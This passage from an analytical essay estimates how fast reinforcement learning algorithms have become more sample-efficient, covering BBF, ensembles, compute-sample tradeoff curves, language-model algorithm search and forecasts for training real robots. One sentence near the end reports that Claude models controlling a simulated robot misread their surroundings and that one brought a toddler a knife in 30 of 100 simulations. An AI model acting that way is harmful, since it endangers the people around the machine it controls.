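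By median score, Dueling DQN beats C51 in short runs but loses to it in long ones. Korkmaz's theorem describes how a ranking can reverse in this way. It concerns regret, the total reward that an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that plays perfectly from the start. Take a model with *d* adjustable features, and let *I* be the error that remains even when the model fits as well as it can. Leaving out constants and the length of an episode, the regret after *K* episodes is roughly

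*d*·√*K* + √*d*·*I*·*K*.

The first term is the regret from learning *d* features from limited data. The second is the regret from the permanent error, and it grows faster as training continues. Suppose a small model has 10 features and an error of 0.05, while a large one has 40 features and an error of 0.005. The small model does better at first, with a regret of about 2,600 after 10,000 episodes, compared with about 4,300 for the large one. Their regrets are equal at about 56,000 episodes. After a million, the small model's regret is about 168,000 and the large model's is about 72,000.

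The theorem assumes that value estimates are linear in the features, that episodes have a fixed length, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. It also compares worst cases, so the problem on which the large model does badly at first may differ from the one on which the small model does badly later. The theorem therefore shows that rankings can reverse, but not that C51 must lose to Dueling DQN after 100,000 steps of Atari.

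Settings may explain part of C51's poor result. Its median was 0.09 with settings that DrQ's developers had chosen for an agent based on Dueling DQN. Data-efficient Rainbow, which predicts return distributions as C51 does, reaches 0.19 with its own settings in Schwarzer and colleagues' table. Rainbow's other components may also have raised its score, but the comparison suggests that each old algorithm needs its own tuning before ranking them. The baseline for a given threshold should then be the old algorithm that reaches it with the fewest samples, whatever its rank after 200 million frames.

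### How compute buys samples

The simplest way to use more computation to reduce the number of samples needed is to make more updates per environment step, which is called raising the replay ratio. This works up to a point, after which the network tends to overfit to its early experience and learn poorly from later experience. SR-SPR, a 2022 version of SPR, periodically resets part of the network to random values and lets the agent relearn from its stored steps, which made replay ratios as high as 16 usable.

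Larger networks can save samples too, but usually not without other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened SR-SPR's network, its score peaked at one to two times the normal width and then collapsed. BBF uses a deeper type of network at four times the normal width, and it keeps its advantage because of several additions:

- stronger resets, which move the image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random values instead of 20%;
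- targets that use 10 real rewards just after a reset and gradually shorten to 3;
- a discount factor that rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period;
- weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small to limit overfitting;
- a slowly changing copy of the network for calculating targets.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed parts of the agent one at a time, with 15 runs per game. Performance fell substantially without resets or without SPR's auxiliary prediction task. Weight decay mattered more at a replay ratio of 8 than at 2, as expected if frequent updates cause overfitting. The target copy was critical for BBF but made only a modest difference to SR-SPR. Removing noisy networks did not significantly change scores and saved a lot of computation.

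Most of these additions are new values or schedules for existing settings, so the gains might have come from tuning BBF to the benchmark's 26 games. To check, the researchers repeated the tests on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark, where each component also led to a large improvement.

BBF's gain over SR-SPR also doesn't come from longer computation. The table shows interquartile means on Atari 100k and the GPU time for one run on one game.

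| Agent | Interquartile mean | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SR-SPR | 0.63 | 6 |
| BBF | 1.05 | 5 |
| EfficientZero | 1.02 | 34 |
| IRIS | 0.50 | 84 |

IRIS, like SimPLe, trains in a learned model of the game. GPU-hours are a rough measure, and EfficientZero also needs about 512 processor cores, but the performance gap between BBF and SR-SPR is large at similar GPU time. BBF's larger network would give it a computational advantage if the two were compared only at the same replay ratio, but extra computation can't explain the gap when GPU time is equal.

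A higher replay ratio doesn't necessarily mean more updates in total. At a ratio of 2, BBF matched DQN's final score across 55 games in under 200,000 steps, and so in fewer than 400,000 updates. DQN makes 12.5 million updates in its 50 million steps. BBF needed at least 250 times fewer samples and about 31 times fewer updates. Each BBF update takes much more computation, however, so its total computation could still be higher or lower than DQN's. The replay ratio alone isn't enough to determine which; that requires comparing the computation each agent used to reach that score.

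Ensembles are another way to use more computation. MeanQ-BBF, which Feigenbaum and colleagues published in November 2026, averages the value estimates of five copies of BBF. If the copies' errors were independent, averaging would cut the typical random error by more than half. Each copy has its own replay buffer to keep the errors as independent as possible.

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Relative GPU time |
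|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |
| Widened BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |

The ensemble uses more than five times as much compute as BBF because each of its five copies calculates its targets using estimates from all five, for 25 sets of estimates per step instead of one. It still outperforms a single wide network of similar size, and uses less compute. The wide network wasn't retuned, however, so a better-tuned version might avoid the drop to 0.72.

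The experiment doesn't show that an ensemble is the best use of eight times the computation. All three agents ran at a replay ratio of 2. BBF scored 1.05 at a ratio of 8, which takes about four times as much computation as a ratio of 2. If the two papers' scores are comparable, extra updates gave a better result than the ensemble with half the computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at higher ratios as well, but that would require still more computation. A comparison at equal GPU time would show whether the ensemble adds anything that more updates can't.

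### Curves of equal performance

Two studies from 2025 measured how many samples a given amount of computation saves. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, the researchers trained the same algorithm at different replay ratios and recorded how many samples it needed to reach a fixed score. The results fit the formula

S = *F* + (β/σ)^α,

where σ is the replay ratio, *F* is a floor, and α and β are constants for the task and score. The total computation is proportional to the network's size, the batch size, the replay ratio and S, all multiplied together. Each replay ratio thus gives one point on a plot of samples against computation. The points form a curve of equal performance, because the agent reaches the same score at every one of them. A higher score has a curve of its own, farther from the origin.

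In an invented example, the floor is 200,000 samples and the other term is 400,000 divided by the square root of the replay ratio.

| Replay ratio | Samples to threshold | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 16 | 300,000 | 4.8 million |
| 64 | 250,000 | 16 million |

Halving the samples from 600,000 to 300,000 takes eight times as many updates. The next step more than triples the updates and saves only another 17% of the samples. No replay ratio brings S below 200,000, so any saving beyond that has to come from a larger network or a different algorithm. If researchers start with the exchanges that add the fewest updates per sample saved, a best-so-far series will fall quickly and then more slowly, even if ideas keep improving at a constant rate.

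The researchers checked their formula on 12 simulated robot tasks with three algorithms. They fitted it to results at some replay ratios, and it predicted results well at ratios outside that range. They also found that the best batch size and learning rate fall as the replay ratio rises. Settings chosen at a ratio of 2 worked less well at other ratios, especially high ones. Someone who gives an old algorithm more updates without adjusting these settings will therefore underestimate what it could do.

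Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, extended the formula to the size of the network, *N*:

S = *F* + (*a*/σ)^α + (*b*/*N*)^β.

The formula adds the two terms, so raising only the replay ratio leaves the term for network size unchanged, and vice versa. For each value of S, one combination of replay ratio and network size uses the least computation. With the same computation, raising only the replay ratio required on average 1.26 times as many samples as the best combination, and enlarging only the network required 1.11 times as many. Many combinations near the best one worked about equally well, so a fair baseline doesn't need an exhaustive search. The formula's average error was 10% on the combinations used to fit it and 18% on ones outside their range.

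A larger network also changes which batch size works best. Large batches normally help by making updates more precise, but a small network produces poor targets for its own training, and fitting those more precisely can increase its error on steps it hasn't trained on. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the targets were the main problem by training a separate network to imitate them. Even a large network had a high error when it was trained on a small network's targets. Larger networks produce better targets, so they can benefit from larger batches.

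These curves can separate the effect of computation from algorithmic progress. Adding computation moves an algorithm along its own curve, while a better algorithm has a curve closer to the origin. The ratio between the old and new methods' curves, measured at the amount of computation the new method used, is the saving that computation can't explain. Both studies cover simulated robots, so their constants may not hold for Atari, but the procedure would be the same.

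### Dividing the gain into factors

Dividing up a gain in sample efficiency requires four values of S for the same task and threshold. Suppose an old algorithm and a method published 36 months later give these results.

| Run | Samples to threshold | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm as published | 20 million | – |
| Old algorithm, retuned | 4 million | 5 (retuning) |
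| Old algorithm, retuned, with the new method's compute | 2 million | 2 (added compute) |
| New method | 1 million | 2 (remaining algorithmic gain) |

The factors multiply:

total gain = retuning × added compute × remaining algorithmic gain = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20.

A 20-fold gain over 36 months is 4.3 doublings, or one every 8.3 months. The remaining algorithmic gain is a single doubling, so its doubling time is 36 months. The 8.3-month figure is the relevant one for someone training a robot, who benefits from the whole saving wherever it came from. The 36-month figure measures how fast new ideas reduce the need for samples.

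In this example, retuning accounts for 2.3 of the 4.3 doublings. Giving retuning its own doubling time would be misleading, because the better settings may have been available from the start and nobody had looked for them.

The last factor is whatever remains after the other two, so it includes their errors. If the researcher spent all the extra computation on updates and the old algorithm needed 1.26 times as many samples as it would have with the best split, its true S in the third row would be about 1.59 million. The algorithmic factor would then be 1.59 instead of 2, and its doubling time would rise from 36 to 54 months. Differences in evaluation rules, lucky runs and unequal tuning also affect this factor. Tuning is unequal if the researcher spends a week on the old algorithm when the new method's developers spent months on theirs, or if the researcher tunes only the old algorithm and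 leaves the new one as published.

Published papers rarely contain all four runs. The comparison between Rainbow and SimPLe lacks the second row because Kielak changed the settings and the replay ratio together. The comparison still gives a combined factor for retuning and compute, and reporting that factor is better than guessing how to divide it. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained their retuned Rainbow with one update every four steps, so their plot might supply the missing row for that version.

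The size of each factor can depend on the order of the changes. Suppose the old algorithm gets the extra compute before it is retuned, and S falls only from 20 million to 16 million because the original settings are wrong for so many updates. Retuning then lowers S to 2 million. In this order, compute contributes a factor of 1.25 instead of 2, and retuning contributes 8 instead of 5. The geometric means over both orders are about 1.6 for compute and 6.3 for retuning. The product is 10 in either order, so the remaining algorithmic gain is the same.

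The order in which the two changes are added matters more when the new method is what makes the extra compute useful. For example, the retuned old algorithm might need 4 million samples with any amount of compute, because its training collapses with more updates. The new method might also need 4 million with the old amount of compute, but only 1 million with the new amount. Neither change alone saves any samples, but together they give a fourfold saving, so whichever is added second gets all the credit.

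A good objection to subtracting compute at all is that finding ways to use more computation without collapse is itself algorithmic progress. Perhaps much of the progress since 2020 was of this kind. SR-SPR's resets made higher replay ratios usable, and BBF's additions made a larger network usable. But the objection doesn't apply to SimPLe, because ordinary Rainbow could already make good use of a replay ratio of 8.

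A reasonable rule is to let the old algorithm use any amount of compute up to the new method's total, with settings tuned for each amount, and to take its best result. The compute factor is then never below 1, and any gain the old algorithm can't match counts as algorithmic. In the example with the collapsing algorithm, the compute factor is 1 and the algorithmic factor is 4. In the Rainbow case, SimPLe has no algorithmic gain at the scores Kielak measured.

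The rule still requires distinguishing retuning from a new algorithm, and BBF shows that the distinction is unclear. Changing the number of rewards in a target from 3 to 10 is retuning, but making it shrink from 10 to 3 after each reset takes a little new code. One workable definition is that a change is retuning if the old program already has a setting for it, and algorithmic otherwise. Other definitions are possible, but analysts should choose one before calculating the factors.

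### Algorithm search by language models

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) automates both kinds of change. A language model rewrites parts of a working reinforcement learning program, separately for each task. It can change how the program processes observations, calculates value targets, measures errors, updates the policy and encourages exploration. The search first changes one part at a time and later allows changes to several parts together.

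The system screens candidates in stages to save compute. It trains each candidate once for 50,000 steps, the more promising ones twice for 200,000 steps, and the best five three times for a million steps. For 230 candidates, this takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for full training runs of every candidate.

The evolved programs scored higher than their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, the median improvement over 17 tasks was 39.8%. But those searches started from the researchers' own implementation of SAC, which was weak on several tasks. When the searches started from better open-source versions on nine of the tasks, the median improvement was only 2.6%.

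| HalfCheetah, SAC version | Original score | Score after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 5,094 | 9,054 |
| CleanRL (open source) | 11,002 | 11,065 |

The search improved the first version by 78%, but the improved version still scored well below the unmodified CleanRL program. A paper reporting only the first row would have seemed to show a major algorithmic advance. Most of the gain made up for a poor implementation, as in the comparisons with badly tuned versions of Rainbow.

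Even the improvements over open-source versions are probably too high, because the system picks the finalist with the best average over three runs and reports that same average. Scores on Hopper varied so much between runs that picking the best of five equally good programs would add more than 400 points on average, and the reported gain over CleanRL was 472. In an extreme case, the robot task Pick Place, the evolved program's mean score was 141 times the original's. The whole gain came from one run that scored 2,887.3, while the other two scored 2.9 and 3.9.

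The search also uses samples that don't appear in the final training curve. Testing 230 candidates for 50,000 steps each takes 11.5 million steps, and the five finalists take another 15 million. The search therefore takes at least 26.5 million steps, not counting the middle stage, to find a program that then trains for 1 million. This hardly matters in a simulator, but running the search on a physical robot would defeat the purpose of saving samples on that robot. Ordinary tuning also uses samples that the curve omits, but per-task search uses more of them and makes them easier to count. The dataset should list these samples in a separate column next to S.

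The compute spent on the search is easier to justify if the discovered program also works elsewhere. Li and colleagues tried four of their programs on other simulated robots. Three improved results on six or seven of the eight tasks outside their own search, which suggests they contain something generally useful. The fourth improved only two, and it relied on fixed step counts that suited its original task. Similar changes appeared in separate searches. In 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, the language model replaced the usual squared error with a measure that gives less weight to very large errors.

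An evolved program that helps only on the task used in its search belongs in the series as a retuned baseline, dated October 2026. One that transfers without a new search can more reasonably be counted as an algorithmic gain, provided it beats a strong implementation of the original. The researcher can't calculate S for either kind from the published scores after a million steps and would still need the training curves.

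The same approach could also make fair baselines easier to produce. The system could search for settings that let an old algorithm reach the threshold with the fewest samples, rather than for the highest final score. If the language model could change only existing settings, the search would give the retuning factor. Letting it rewrite the code as well would show how much further the old algorithm could go. Researchers would then need to check each result with new training runs that the search had not used.

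## What a doubling time can support in a forecast

Suppose a company wants to train a robot arm by trial and error on the real machine, and wants to know when this will be affordable. If the best algorithm needs S samples today and the company can pay for B samples, then

wait = doubling time × log2(S / B).

All the inputs in this example are invented. The best algorithm for the task needs 20 million steps. The arm makes 10 decisions per second but spends half its time putting objects back in place, so it collects 18,000 steps an hour. Running and supervising it costs $27 an hour, or $0.0015 per step. Training would take 1,111 hours and cost $30,000. The company has $2,000, enough for 1.33 million steps, so S has to fall by a factor of 15. If training also had to fit into one eight-hour shift, S would have to fall by a factor of 139.

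| Limit | Affordable steps | Doublings needed | At 6 months each | At 12 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1.33 million | 3.9 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 hours on one arm | 144,000 | 7.1 | 3.6 years | 7.1 years | 14.2 years |

If the figure of 20 million steps is wrong by a factor of two, the wait changes by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so it matters more when the target is further away. The doubling times for Dorner's tasks span almost the full range in the table. At the rate estimated earlier for the latest gains on Atari 100k, about ten years per doubling, the company would wait 39 years for its $2,000 robot.

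Cheaper hardware would also shorten the wait for the $2,000 target. If the cost per step halves every 48 months while S halves every 12, the cost of training halves every 9.6 months, and the wait falls from 3.9 years to 3.1. But a cheaper arm doesn't move faster, so the company would need a better algorithm or several arms working at once to meet the eight-hour limit.

### Rates for computation

Forecasters more often use estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given result is falling. Hernandez and Brown estimated that it halves every 16 months, using image classifiers, for which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still includes this rate among several in its projections. The rate is now mainly of historical interest, because most estimates for language models are of faster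 declines.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in AI vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. The plausible range is 1 to 50, largely because the estimated benefit of extra computation differs between model families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

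MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the fastest rate here and uses the method closest to Dorner's. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model and fits a line to them. It then averages the results using subjective weights. Epoch AI warns that lines fitted to a handful of points have occasionally implied absurd gains of up to 30,000-fold a year. Dorner's shorter series carry the same risk.

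| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three sources nearly agree, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a threefold annual gain from the falling price of running models, whereas the 2024 estimate in the table concerns the cost of training them.

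"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates can also include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with different combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months. In reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data, so the closest equivalent to better data is better exploration. Recordings of people doing the task would also help, but S doesn't count them.

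None of these rates can substitute for a doubling time in the robot example. Computation also gets cheaper as chips improve, but an hour of experience on a real robot still takes an hour to collect.

### Dependence on scale and on the reference algorithm

Part of the disagreement may come from how much computation is used in the comparison. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the networks behind current language models, and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. They measured prediction error after subtracting the part they assumed no model could remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to get the error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The gain from switching to Transformers therefore grows with the amount of computation.

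The choice of baseline can create the appearance of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of models that all use one design, a Transformer that runs only part of its network for each word, while their developers keep increasing the computation. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but by 0% when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the gain over an ordinary Transformer is always twofold.

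Something similar could happen with samples. Suppose each extra 100 points multiplies the number of samples an old agent needs by four and the number a new agent needs by two.

| Score | Old agent | New agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 million | 2 million | 2 |
| 200 | 16 million | 4 million | 4 |
| 300 | 64 million | 8 million | 8 |

If researchers train the same new agent to 100 points one year, 200 the next and 300 the year after, and each time estimate how many samples the old agent would have needed for that score, the measured gain doubles every year even though the agent hasn't improved.

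Dorner's method avoids this problem because the score threshold stays fixed. At 200 points the ratio is 4 in every year, and a different reference algorithm would change only the starting level. The measured gain still depends on scale, since it would be twice as large with a threshold of 300 points.

Published results show this dependence, but not always in the same direction. The retuned Rainbow's advantage over the standard version shrank from at least tenfold at a low score to at most fourfold at a higher one. LASER, the last Atari algorithm in Dorner's data, did very well at 200 million frames but set no record for sample efficiency at the lower scores. Dorner attributes this to its unusually straight training curve, which rose too slowly at first. A forecaster should therefore use a threshold close to the performance that the application needs, even if more data are available for an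 easier one.

How much scale matters for language models is still uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two scale-dependent changes, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra computation had become more useful over time. All the estimated changes were positive, but none was statistically significant. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the distortion is small if companies compare algorithms every few months, as they probably do. Reinforcement learning researchers could likewise compare each new agent with the previous best one, at a score that both reach.

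### Costs and changes outside the trend

S covers only the final training run, which can be much shorter than the training done during development. The developers of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2, kept changing its network during the original training. According to Dorner, retraining the final version from scratch took less than a third as long. If development made the robot arm's total three times as large as its final run, the company would need another 1.6 doublings, which would add 10 months to the wait at the fastest rate in the example and 38 months at the slowest.

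If the ratio of development to final training stayed constant, the doubling time would not change. But if newer algorithms need more tuning than older ones, the published trend overstates the rate of progress. Companies could reduce tuning on the real robot by doing some of it in a simulator, provided the best settings there also work on the robot.

Gains on familiar tasks may also not carry over to problems where rewards are hard to find. BBF learns Breakout quickly but makes almost no progress on Private Eye. Many of the improvements behind the trend help the agent learn more from rewards it has already found. If a robot is rewarded only after assembling a whole device, and never does so by chance, training more often on its failures may not help.

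Dorner expected slower progress in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and better exploration can't help. This matters for the forecast because a company may prefer to train an agent on recordings of a human operator rather than let an untrained agent move an expensive machine.

Retuning has diminishing returns, and settings that work on one task may not work on another, so a trend that relied on it would slow down. Incentives could change the rate of progress in either direction. Commercial success with robots would give researchers a stronger reason to save samples, but thousands of robots doing similar work would produce so much data that saving samples might matter less.

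A long trend can still change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's codebase. Since early 2026, a standard measure of prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. On Walker Walk, by contrast, agents fell years behind the trend's predictions. A forecaster can allow for such changes by giving some weight to rates outside the historical range, but can't get those weights from the fitted line.

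### Learning in real time

In most benchmarks, the environment waits while the agent chooses an action and updates its network. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick and watches the game through a camera. The game keeps running at 60 frames per second whether or not the agent is ready.

Each training run lasted 600,000 camera frames at 30 per second, or about five and a half hours. The agent chose an action every other camera frame, so it made 300,000 decisions, three times the Atari 100k budget. It improved on all six games, and the experiments ran for nearly 145 hours without human intervention. The published plots show the average reward since the start of training, which lags behind the agent's current performance, so they can't be used to calculate an S comparable with Dorner's.

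The experiments show that training on a physical machine can be practical and cheap. The setup costs less than $1,000 to build. Early versions wore out gears, loosened screws and damaged the joystick, so the researchers replaced weak parts, smoothed the movements, and wrote software that briefly switches off a motor when its current gets too high. Such improvements reduce the cost per sample without changing S.

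Learning in real time also limits how much an agent can use extra computation to reduce the number of samples it needs. The Physical Atari agent makes one network update for every two decisions, while BBF at its best makes eight updates per decision. A BBF run takes about 5 GPU-hours for 1.9 hours of play, so on that hardware training would fall behind unless the game paused. A forecast for a physical robot therefore needs to include computation time as well as sample count, since either can limit how quickly the robot learns.

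The joystick also responds about 165 milliseconds after an image appears on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay lasts about two and a half decision intervals. An S from a simulator without it may be too low for the real machine.

A company may also have to pay for training more than once. Javed and colleagues moved trained agents to a second robot of identical design, and performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. Further training on the new robot improved performance in the two games where they tried it. Equipping a factory would thus require some extra samples for each machine, although probably far fewer than training from scratch.

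### Agents that start with knowledge

All the doubling times in Dorner's study describe agents that learn a task from scratch. General-purpose AI models can learn a task without starting from scratch. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes.

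The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. Loading a dishwasher was much harder, and all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

For the tasks it can do, such a model might enter a best-so-far series with an S of five episodes or fewer, which would look like a very large jump in sample efficiency. A model that succeeded without any practice would have an S of zero, so both 1/S and the logarithm in the trend fit would be undefined. In both cases S is low because of knowledge from earlier training, which S does not count.

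A sample count can also miss the samples used to train the robot's controller. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. If that controller learned to walk in a simulator, the count should include its training steps.

One solution is to keep pretrained agents in a separate series and list their earlier training data next to S. Adding the two numbers makes little sense because a page of text isn't equivalent to any fixed number of robot steps. Costs are easier to add in a forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pretraining costs $10 million and reduces the samples the robot arm needs from 20 million to 200,000, and that those 200,000 samples cost $300.

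| Tasks sharing the model | Pretraining cost per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $100,300 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,300 |

S falls 100-fold in both cases, but only the second total fits the $2,000 budget. With enough users, the company could afford the robot immediately, without the 3.9 doublings the original forecast required. So a slow trend for agents that learn from scratch doesn't imply that useful robots are far away.

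General models are already serious competitors to specialized ones. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra has beaten leading models built for robots at handling objects. But a success rate isn't enough to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. In the paper's own tests, Claude models controlling a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

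### A forecast from 2016

A 2016 survey asked AI experts when AI would beat human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play and with no game-specific knowledge. The typical answer gave this a 50% chance within five years, but when the question was framed differently, respondents gave a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years.

DQN used 200 million frames to beat professional testers on almost half of its games. Matching that performance in 20 minutes, or 72,000 frames, would take 11.4 doublings in sample efficiency. At Dorner's 10.8 months per doubling for DQN's median score, counting from February 2015, this would have happened in mid-2025. Reaching it in 2021 would have required a doubling every six to seven months. Both calculations are probably too pessimistic for the survey task, because novices are easier to beat than professionals.

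It is unclear whether the forecast came true. EfficientZero appeared in 2021, on the forecast's schedule, and reached a median of 109% of the professional score after 100,000 steps. Twenty minutes allows only 18,000 steps, when its median would have been about 20% if it rose in a straight line. That might be enough to beat a novice, but the survey didn't define how well a novice plays. The benchmark also has only 26 games, so winning all of them would still cover less than half of the 57-game suite.

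The survey's wording makes the outcome even harder to judge. *Atari early* (AI Impacts, 2020) explains that a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to, so the lack of a published demonstration by 2021 doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Another task was to beat professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice. Respondents gave this only a 10% chance by 2021, but Agent57 did it on the 57-game suite in 2020.

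People still seem to have a large advantage over AI when a game is new to both. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports Julian Togelius's finding that humans learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model. A current language model might do well on Atari after 20 minutes, but it has probably read about the games, which would break the condition that the player has no game-specific knowledge. A fair test would give human novices and an agent trained from scratch 20 minutes each on the full set of games.
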